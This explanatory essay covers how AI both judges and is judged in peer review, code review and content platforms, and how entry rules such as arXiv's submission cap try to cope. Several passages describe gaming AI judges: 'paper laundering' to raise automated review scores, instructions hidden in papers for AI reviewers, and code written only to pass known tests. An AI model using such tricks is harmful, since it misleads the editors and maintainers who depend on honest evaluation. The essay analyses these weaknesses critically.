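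In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used AI to improve human reviews instead. At ICLR 2025, they randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model. The system pointed out vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group.

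Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 examples. All the examples came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These rates don't show whether the feedback improved selection, because a conference can accept the same share of papers while choosing better ones.

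Newer models write better reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews that well-paid experts had written of 124 draft papers. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors judged the reviews blind, and both preferred the AI reviews. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

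That is strong evidence that a current LLM can give authors useful criticism, but King and Worthington did not measure whether the advice improved the papers. The reviewers' main task was also to help authors revise, whereas a reader facing 40,000 papers needs to know which are worth reading. Thorough lists of faults do not necessarily produce a good ranking.

### AI scores and conference decisions

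*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's 2026 decisions. It uses 8,015 papers that had at least one review classified as AI-generated and at least one that was not. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for AI scores is 71%, and guessing would give 50%.

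This comparison favours the human scores. Most ICLR reviews were not AI-generated, so a typical paper's human average drew on more reviews and had less random error. Area chairs may also have given more weight to reviews that seemed human. The decision is also an imperfect measure of quality, as the experiments with two committees showed.

Baumann and colleagues also generated new reviews of 60 ICLR papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more, with a correlation of 0.20 between two reviews of the same ICLR 2026 paper, and chance could explain that difference in a sample of 60 papers.

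Paper quality may explain only a small part of the 0.49 correlation between AI reviewers. If the correlation of 0.20 between human reviewers comes entirely from quality, a single human score has a correlation of about 0.45 with quality. An AI score that has a correlation of 0.15 with that human score then has a correlation of about 0.34 with quality. Quality alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.11 between two such AI scores. The rest of the 0.49 would come from something the AI reviewers share with one another but not with people, which could be a common bias or a real merit that human reviewers miss.

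AI judges also differ greatly in how highly they rate papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested six models on 150 papers and found that their average ratings ranged from 3.95, a borderline rejection, to 8.43, close to acceptance. Three of the models rated at least 96% of the papers weak accept or better, while another did so for 7%. For comparison, the acceptance rate at ICLR 2026 was 27.4%.

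An evaluator that scores too generously does little harm if an editor uses its scores only to rank papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and measured its agreement with the true outcomes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a fixed pass mark, agreement was about 0.05, and averaging repeated runs barely helped. When the researchers moved the pass mark so that the model rejected the right share of papers, agreement from a single run rose to 0.29.

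A judge can also grade the same work differently from one run to the next. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had two current models grade AI agents' work on open research problems. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. In *VeeReview* (2026), a smaller open-weight model gave the same score three times to only five of 19 pull requests. Even consistent grades may be wrong, since a judge that fails every submission is perfectly consistent.

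### How many conference reviews AI writes

ICLR let reviewers use LLMs in 2026 if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Baumann and colleagues report that Pangram's detector, which Reimers and Waldfogel had used on ebooks, classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated.

False alarms on purely human reviews appear to be rare. Pangram ran the detector on conference reviews from 2022 and found that it classified no human-written ones as fully AI-generated. NeurIPS cites internal and external audits that found a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 80 of the ICLR reviews would be wrongly flagged.

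The detector makes more mistakes on reviews that people wrote and then polished with AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found a false-positive rate of about 3% for these reviews. Even if all the other ICLR reviews had been polished this way, the true share of fully AI-generated reviews would still be above 18%.

A different detector gives a much lower figure. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared the two on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers:

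| Classification | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human-written, refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human-written | 44% | 34% |

Both detectors suggest that AI contributed to more than half of the reviews. Their estimates differ on how often it supplied the opinions as well as the wording, which matters more for selection. The true figures for these reviews are unknown, so the comparison cannot show which detector is right.

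AI use was also common where organisers had banned it. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied ICML 2026, which banned some reviewers from using LLMs and let others use them to understand papers and polish their writing. Pangram's detector classified only 52% of sampled reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, and 37% for other papers. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM.

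Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to each policy and compared their scores for the same 940 papers. The average scores were almost identical, but this is weak evidence that AI leaves scores unchanged, because the policies changed the share of human-written reviews by only 13 percentage points. If AI involvement raised a score by half a point on the six-point scale, the average would have risen by about 0.06 points, which is within the study's margin of error.

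### What sways a judge besides quality

LLM judges can favour whichever item comes first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models to choose the better of two answers, with the order randomised and a prompt designed to reduce bias. All nine still favoured the first answer. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026. Running each comparison in both orders exposes the bias but doubles the number of judgements needed.

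Human judges can also mistake length for quality. At ICML 2026, area chairs rated reviews 0.20 standard deviations higher for each additional 1,000 characters, and the average review had about 3,600. Longer reviews may be better, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at NeurIPS in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding information. A preference for length could have inflated the ratings of AAAI's AI reviews, which respondents considered both more thorough and too long. An LLM trained on human ratings could acquire the same preference.

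Evidence that LLMs prefer their own writing is harder to interpret. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite papers, then compared review scores before and after. Rewriting tended to raise scores more when the reviewer was a GPT model than when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. This could be self-preference, but GPT reviewers might respond more strongly to any rewriting. Testing papers rewritten by Claude as well could separate the two explanations.

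LLMs may also prefer AI-written text in general. King and Worthington cite a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues that found such a preference, so they repeated their comparison with the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The former editors' preference for the AI reviews also suggests that this bias does not explain the whole result.

The bias would matter more if people let AI search for products, books or papers on their behalf. Suppose an assistant chooses between two equally good products, one described by an AI and the other by its seller, and picks the first 60% of the time. That seller gets 40% of the sales instead of 50%, a loss of a fifth. She can avoid this loss by having an LLM rewrite her description, which makes the descriptions more alike without improving either product.

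### Why a panel of judges adds little

Averaging several judges removes errors that differ between them but keeps errors they share. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, the share of one judge's error variance that remains after averaging k judges is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 64%. If the errors were independent, only 10% would remain.

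| Correlation of errors | Three judges | Ten judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 59% | 45% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 60% |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Kohli measured among the nine models, which came from seven families. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The models judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The nine models provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

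Newer models still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. But adding less accurate judges because their errors are more independent does not always make the majority right more often.

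Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two judges each accept a share p of false claims, the share that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each judge's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. In tests of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' judgements. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly.

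Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check misses a model that accepts only the false claim, because its answers are consistent. An editor could likewise ask a model whether paper A is better than paper B, and then whether B is better than A. This would expose contradictions but not a consistent preference for the worse paper.

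The text of AI reviews also varies less than that of human reviews. Baumann and colleagues generated AI reviews and found that those of the same paper were 8.7% more alike than human ones, by a measure of similarity in meaning and language. Claude's most common phrase appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%. A second AI review is therefore less likely than a second human review to raise something new.

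### Writing for the judge

Authors who know that an LLM will score their work can revise it to suit the LLM. Baumann and colleagues call this *paper laundering* when the changes are cosmetic. They gave an LLM each paper's text and its AI review, had it rewrite the paper without new experiments, and resubmitted the rewritten paper to AI reviewers.

Rewriting papers raised their scores from automated reviewers by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriters and reviewers. Rewriting one paper cost about $0.25. The rewriter mostly changed the style, adding cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust", but some of the larger changes introduced interpretations that the results did not support. The rewritten papers also became 6.5% more similar to one another. These tests used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer automated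 reviewers may be harder to influence. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid.

How much laundering (rewriting a paper to raise its score) damages selection depends on which papers are laundered. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, and laundering raises a paper's score by one standard deviation without changing its quality. If every paper is laundered, all scores rise equally and the correlation stays at 0.6. If a random half are laundered, it falls to 0.54. If only papers of below-average quality are laundered, it falls to 0.23, because many weak papers now score above better ones. Honest authors then have a reason to launder too, and if they all do, the old ranking returns, but every paper has had to be rewritten.

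Authors can also generate many versions and keep the one that scores best. If a judge's score varies randomly by half a point between equally good versions, the best of ten will score about 0.8 points above the average by luck alone. An author who can query the judge freely can therefore get a higher score by using more computing time.

Human reviewers can be fooled too, but a trick that works on one may fail on the next. Baumann and colleagues argue that AI judges are more vulnerable because the same rewriting works on several models. The trick would be even more valuable if a conference relied on one well-known model. Correctness checks are more robust, because the proof checker Lean rejects an invalid proof however well it is written. But a programmer can write code that passes the known tests and fails on everything else.

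### Agents reviewing agents

In software, AI already reviews many of the code changes that AI produces. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, agents alone had reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both 31%. Only 16% of all the pull requests therefore had any recorded human participation.

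These figures may understate human oversight, because a maintainer can read and merge a change without leaving a comment. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, recorded human participation was similarly low for both, at 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

The human comments differed more. On agents' pull requests in those projects, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on humans' pull requests. Some maintainers were evidently directing the work as well as judging it. Duma and colleagues did not measure code quality, so their data cannot show whether agent-only reviews let more faults through.

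A reviewing agent can run tests, read every changed line and respond within minutes, however many pull requests arrive. But if the agent that wrote a change misunderstood what the project needs, a reviewer built on a similar model may share the misunderstanding and approve the change. The correlation of about 0.4 between frontier judges from different providers suggests that choosing a reviewer from another company would remove only part of this risk.

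## Caps, bans, fees and labels

A platform can try to receive fewer items instead of evaluating more. An entry rule restores some of the burden that AI removed, which may take the form of a fee, a wait, a favour from a colleague or the risk of a penalty. As with Spence's signals, the rule improves selection only if it burdens people with weak work more than people with good work.

Most of the evidence on these rules so far comes from counting submissions before and after they took effect, which doesn't measure quality. The measure of a game's quality here is the share of its player reviews that recommend it.

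### Four new rules at arXiv

arXiv tightened its rules four times in a year:

| Date | Rule | New cost to authors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science surveys and position papers need proof of peer review | Waiting for a journal or conference to accept the paper |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author | Finding someone to vouch for them |
| May 2026 | Unchecked AI output can bring a one-year suspension | Checking the paper, or risking the penalty |
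| October 2026 | Two submissions a month per submitter, with at most three active at once | Choosing which papers to send first |

Before the first rule, arXiv was receiving hundreds of survey articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to a statement quoted by 404 Media. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an existing policy. The rule leaves the judgement to journal and conference referees, who also face a surge in submissions. It also covers too few papers to reduce the total much. Even 900 surveys a month would be about 2% of arXiv's submissions in September 2026.

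The endorsement rule affects almost only newcomers. An academic email address used to be enough to start posting, according to Gault (2026). A doctoral student can still ask a supervisor for an endorsement, but an independent researcher may not know anyone to ask. Authors who already had access face no new requirement, however many papers they post.

arXiv suspends authors for carelessness, and CERN Courier reports that it requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added their names without permission. Authors can ask to return after a year, but some must first submit work that has passed peer review, typically three papers.

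The penalty is largely meant to stop people from trying again and again, according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as quoted on the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Suppose a bad paper has a 20% chance of getting past the moderators. Someone who can send ten such papers has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. If moderators suspend the sender after catching the first one, the chance drops to 20%.

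That calculation assumes arXiv can prove the fault. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. Sigurðsson also told CERN Courier that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI tools change and users adapt. Still, honest newcomers only have to check their own papers to comply with the rule.

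### Why the cap may not lower the total

The cap took effect on 1 October 2026. Submissions that month reached a record 42,152, up 4% from September, and both months had 22 weekdays. Submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month, doubling in two years, so the trend alone would have produced about 41,500 in October.

The cap therefore had no visible effect on the total, but one month of data can't rule out a modest one. For example, if October would otherwise have brought 45,000 papers, the cap prevented 6% of them. arXiv applied the cap to every category on the same day, so there is no uncapped category for comparison.

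A cap of two removes only the papers that each person would have sent beyond the second:

Σᵢ max(nᵢ − 2, 0)

where nᵢ is the number of papers that person i would otherwise submit in the month. An invented month with 40,000 submissions shows how small that number can be:

| People | Papers each | Total without cap | Total with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
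| 500 | 8 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 33,500 | | 40,000 | 37,000 |

The cap cuts submissions by 7.5%, but the total returns to 40,000 if 3,000 more people send one paper each the next month. An author can also double their output from three papers a year to six without coming near the cap.

Groups can also avoid the cap, because it applies only to the co-author who submits the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit. Four co-authors who take turns can submit eight papers a month.

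Total submissions may be the wrong measure of success, however. arXiv's main concern is how much of its moderators' time a small share of authors takes up. Suppose that, in the invented month, each paper from the 500 prolific authors takes three times as long to moderate as any other paper. The cap then saves 19% of the moderators' time while reducing submissions by only 7.5%. The number of support tickets and the time good papers spend waiting would be better tests of the rule.

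### The dispute over the cap

arXiv's case starts from the pace of writing before AI. There used to be a practical limit to how many independent papers anyone could produce, Boboris writes, and moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond it. AI has put that limit in doubt. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out good practice for authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools. A uniform rule also replaces limits that, according to Gault, used to depend on each moderator's discretion.

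The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to its volunteers' hours. A researcher with AI tools and automated experiments may now get from a question to a result in days. She argues that if arXiv accepts papers only at the old pace, the public record will fall further behind the research.

She also thinks the cap affects the wrong people. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, but the cap covers every category. A paper mill, which produces fake or worthless papers for sale, can get around it by rotating submitters. A laboratory that finishes three papers at once, or a student posting thesis chapters, has to wait or find a co-author to submit. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so an author whose paper is wrongly rejected still loses half of the month's allowance.

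The cap usually causes only a short delay. A laboratory with three papers ready on 20 October can post the third on 1 November, and one person can still post 24 papers a year. The delay matters most to authors with a deadline or a rival. The cap would matter more if researchers shared single figures, negative results and abandoned analyses, as Avasthi hopes they will, because it discourages posting work in such small pieces.

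Counting rejected papers toward a cap gives authors a reason to send their strongest work first, as the model of submission quotas predicts when authors can rank their own papers. But it also gives authors who expect moderators to misjudge unusual work a reason to hold that work back, since a rejection would use up part of their cap.

Avasthi proposes instead to ask for evidence that the research took place, such as raw data, code and version histories, and to have software check whether the results follow from it. Honest researchers produce these records as they work. This approach would suit laboratory experiments better than philosophical arguments or theoretical papers, which may leave no data to inspect. It would also show whether a result is genuine, but not whether it is worth reading.

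SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, instead turned away papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, apart from some empirical research on AI in society, writes its director, Cohen (2026). It wanted to relieve moderators, gain time to write a policy and encourage authors to go elsewhere. A topic ban is easy to apply, but it excludes good and bad papers alike. New submissions still arrived at a record pace in early 2026, and moderators rejected a much larger share than before.

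### Upload limits and entry fees

Amazon has limited authors to three new self-published titles a day since September 2023, and said then that very few publishers would notice. One account can still release more than 1,000 books a year. The limit may have stopped some automated uploading, but monthly ebook releases kept rising until late 2025. Like arXiv's cap, it doesn't limit growth from people who each publish a few books.

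Steam returns its $100 fee once a game has earned $1,000. Valve considered fees of up to $5,000 when it designed this system in 2017. By fragwyz's revenue estimates, most games earn less than $1,000, so their developers never get the fee back.

Valve's $100 fee has not prevented the surge in releases, partly because it stayed the same while other costs fell. Suppose a simple game once took $5,000 worth of work and now takes $200. The total cost, including the fee, has fallen from $5,100 to $300. To restore the old total, Valve would have to raise the fee to $4,900, which would also exclude hobbyists and many developers in poorer countries.

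A fee deters people who doubt they will earn it back, whether or not their games are good. A developer with a clever puzzle game and no following may have more reason to hesitate than someone who copies a popular game and expects a few hundred people to buy the copy by mistake.

### Bans and limits in software

Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source projects, has changed its terms of service to ban LLM-generated contributions, and that GitHub has announced features for limiting contributions from outsiders. Neither measure depends on whether the code is good, since Codeberg's rule is based on how someone wrote the code and GitHub's features are based on who sent it.

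A ban on AI use relies heavily on contributors' honesty. Only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop disclosed AI use, and some of those disclosures came only after a maintainer asked. If maintainers mainly catch people who admit to using AI, the ban will exclude careful contributors and teach the rest not to disclose it. The ban does still give maintainers a reason to close a suspicious pull request without debating its merits.

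Limiting how many pull requests each person could send would not have stopped most of the flagged ones either. The 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account sent one. Even a lifetime limit of one per account would have let 60% of the requests through. Restricting contributions to existing members would have stopped far more, but it would also have shut out every capable newcomer.

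When cURL ended its bug bounty, it removed a reward rather than charging a fee. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the aim was to remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. If a valid report earns $500 and a careless one has a 1-in-30 chance of being valid, the careless report earns about $17 on average. That amount is more likely to attract someone who can produce the report in one minute with an LLM than someone who needs three hours to write it.

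Ending the bounty also takes away careful researchers' pay. A small deposit could have discouraged careless reports while keeping the reward. In this example, if each invalid report forfeited a $20 deposit, a careless reporter would lose about $3 per report on average. A skilled researcher whose reports are valid half the time would still gain an average of $240 per report.

### What Steam's AI label tells a buyer

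Since January 2024, Valve has required developers to disclose and describe their use of generative AI, distinguishing content made in advance from content generated during play. The January 2026 revision clarified that the rule covers AI-generated content that players encounter, not tools that make development more efficient. A game can therefore receive a label for a single AI-translated menu, but not necessarily for AI-written code.

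*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* examines 508,192 English-language reviews. It compares games that disclose generative AI with games that players have tagged for procedural generation, an older technique in which rules and chance build levels or worlds. The share of reviews recommending the game was:

| Reviews | Procedural generation | Disclosed generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.3% | 68.4% |
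| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% |
| Early Access | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Full releases | 86.8% | 65.7% |
| After at least two hours of play | 91.0% | 79.5% |

The label cannot account for all of this gap, because the two groups contain different kinds of games. The AI games were cheaper on average and more often free, which suggests smaller budgets. The gap was 27.5 percentage points in action games but only 1.6 in simulations.

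Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and about half of those recommended the game. Without those reviews, the recommendation rate for AI games would rise only from 68.4% to about 69.3%. Open objections to AI therefore explain about one percentage point of the 17.9-point gap. The rest could reflect weaker games or a dislike of AI that players didn't mention.

Some players refused to recommend games they had enjoyed. One called a game close to perfect but didn't recommend it because of AI artwork in the scenery. Such a review accurately expresses a moral objection, but it makes the recommendation rate a worse measure of how enjoyable the game is.

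In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words associated with criticism of AI. The rate was 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled games, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to 12.9 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The comparison included only 19 unlabelled games. The word list also included "lazy" and "soulless", which players use about games of every kind, and the study did not control for game quality.

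Buyers who object to AI on principle can use the label to avoid games made with it, but the label is a crude signal of quality. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* cites a study of 584 disclosures, in which developers' descriptions of their AI use ranged from a vague phrase to a detailed account. A buyer can judge whether it matters that AI translated the menus, but has little information if the disclosure is only "some assets use AI."

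Stigma could also change which games carry the label. If disclosure mainly hurts promising games, as Game Oracle's analysis suggests, their developers have more reason than others to hide their use of AI. If 40 of 100 games that use AI are good and all 100 disclose it, 40% of labelled games are good. If half of the good ones hide it, the share falls to 25%. Buyers then have more reason to avoid labelled games, and developers who still disclose have more reason to stop.

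### Deposits, reputation and lotteries

A rule can be harsh on mass producers and easy on newcomers, or the reverse:

| Rule | Newcomer with one good item | Someone with 50 weak items |
|---|---|---|
| Two submissions a month | No cost | A 25-month process, unless others help |
| Endorsement | Must find a sponsor | One sponsor may be enough for all 50 |
| $100 fee per item | $100 | $5,000 |
| $100 deposit, returned on acceptance | Risks $100 | Loses nearly $5,000 |
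| No outside contributions | Shut out | Shut out |
| Lottery for places | One entry | Up to 50 entries, unless there is a cap |

A refundable deposit resembles Spence's education requirement because people with better work expect to lose less money. If a journal keeps a $100 deposit only when it rejects a paper, an author with a 90% chance of acceptance expects to lose $10, and one with a 10% chance expects to lose $90.

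But refundable deposits depend on fair judgement. Huber and colleagues found that the same manuscript was rejected more often under a little-known author's name than under that of his co-author, a Nobel laureate. At those rejection rates, the laureate would expect to lose $23 and the little-known author $65. Hiding names would reduce the difference. A journal could also keep deposits only for clear carelessness, such as invented references, so that honest authors would lose no money if rejected. Steam bases refunds on sales, which penalises good games that nobody finds.

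Reputation saves time because past work helps predict future work. It also rewards early luck, since one fortunate acceptance makes the next easier to get. A project could reduce this effect by giving every newcomer a small allowance and raising it as their work proves useful. But in the pull request data, most accounts behind flagged requests had sent only one, so a maintainer who promises to read every newcomer's first attempt will still have to read most of the slop.

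In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak entries, accept the clearly excellent ones and draw lots for the remaining places. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a draw to award some research grants since 2013. The case for a lottery is strongest where reviewers can't agree. The papers that split the two NeurIPS committees in 2014 already had about an even chance of acceptance, depending on which committee's decision counted. A draw would give them similar odds without long discussions, and no author's name could affect the result.

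A lottery, however, favors people who submit more entries. If each entry has a 10% chance of winning, someone with ten entries has a 65% chance of winning at least once. When entries are easy to produce, a lottery therefore works only if there is a limit on how many each person can submit. The limit protects newcomers as long as others can't submit under borrowed names.

Platforms could also use random selection to learn what their entry rules keep out. arXiv could exempt 1,000 randomly chosen submitters from its cap for six months, then have moderators assess their extra papers without knowing which papers exceeded the cap. If the extra papers met arXiv's standards as often as other submitters' papers, the cap would be delaying work as good as the work it lets in.
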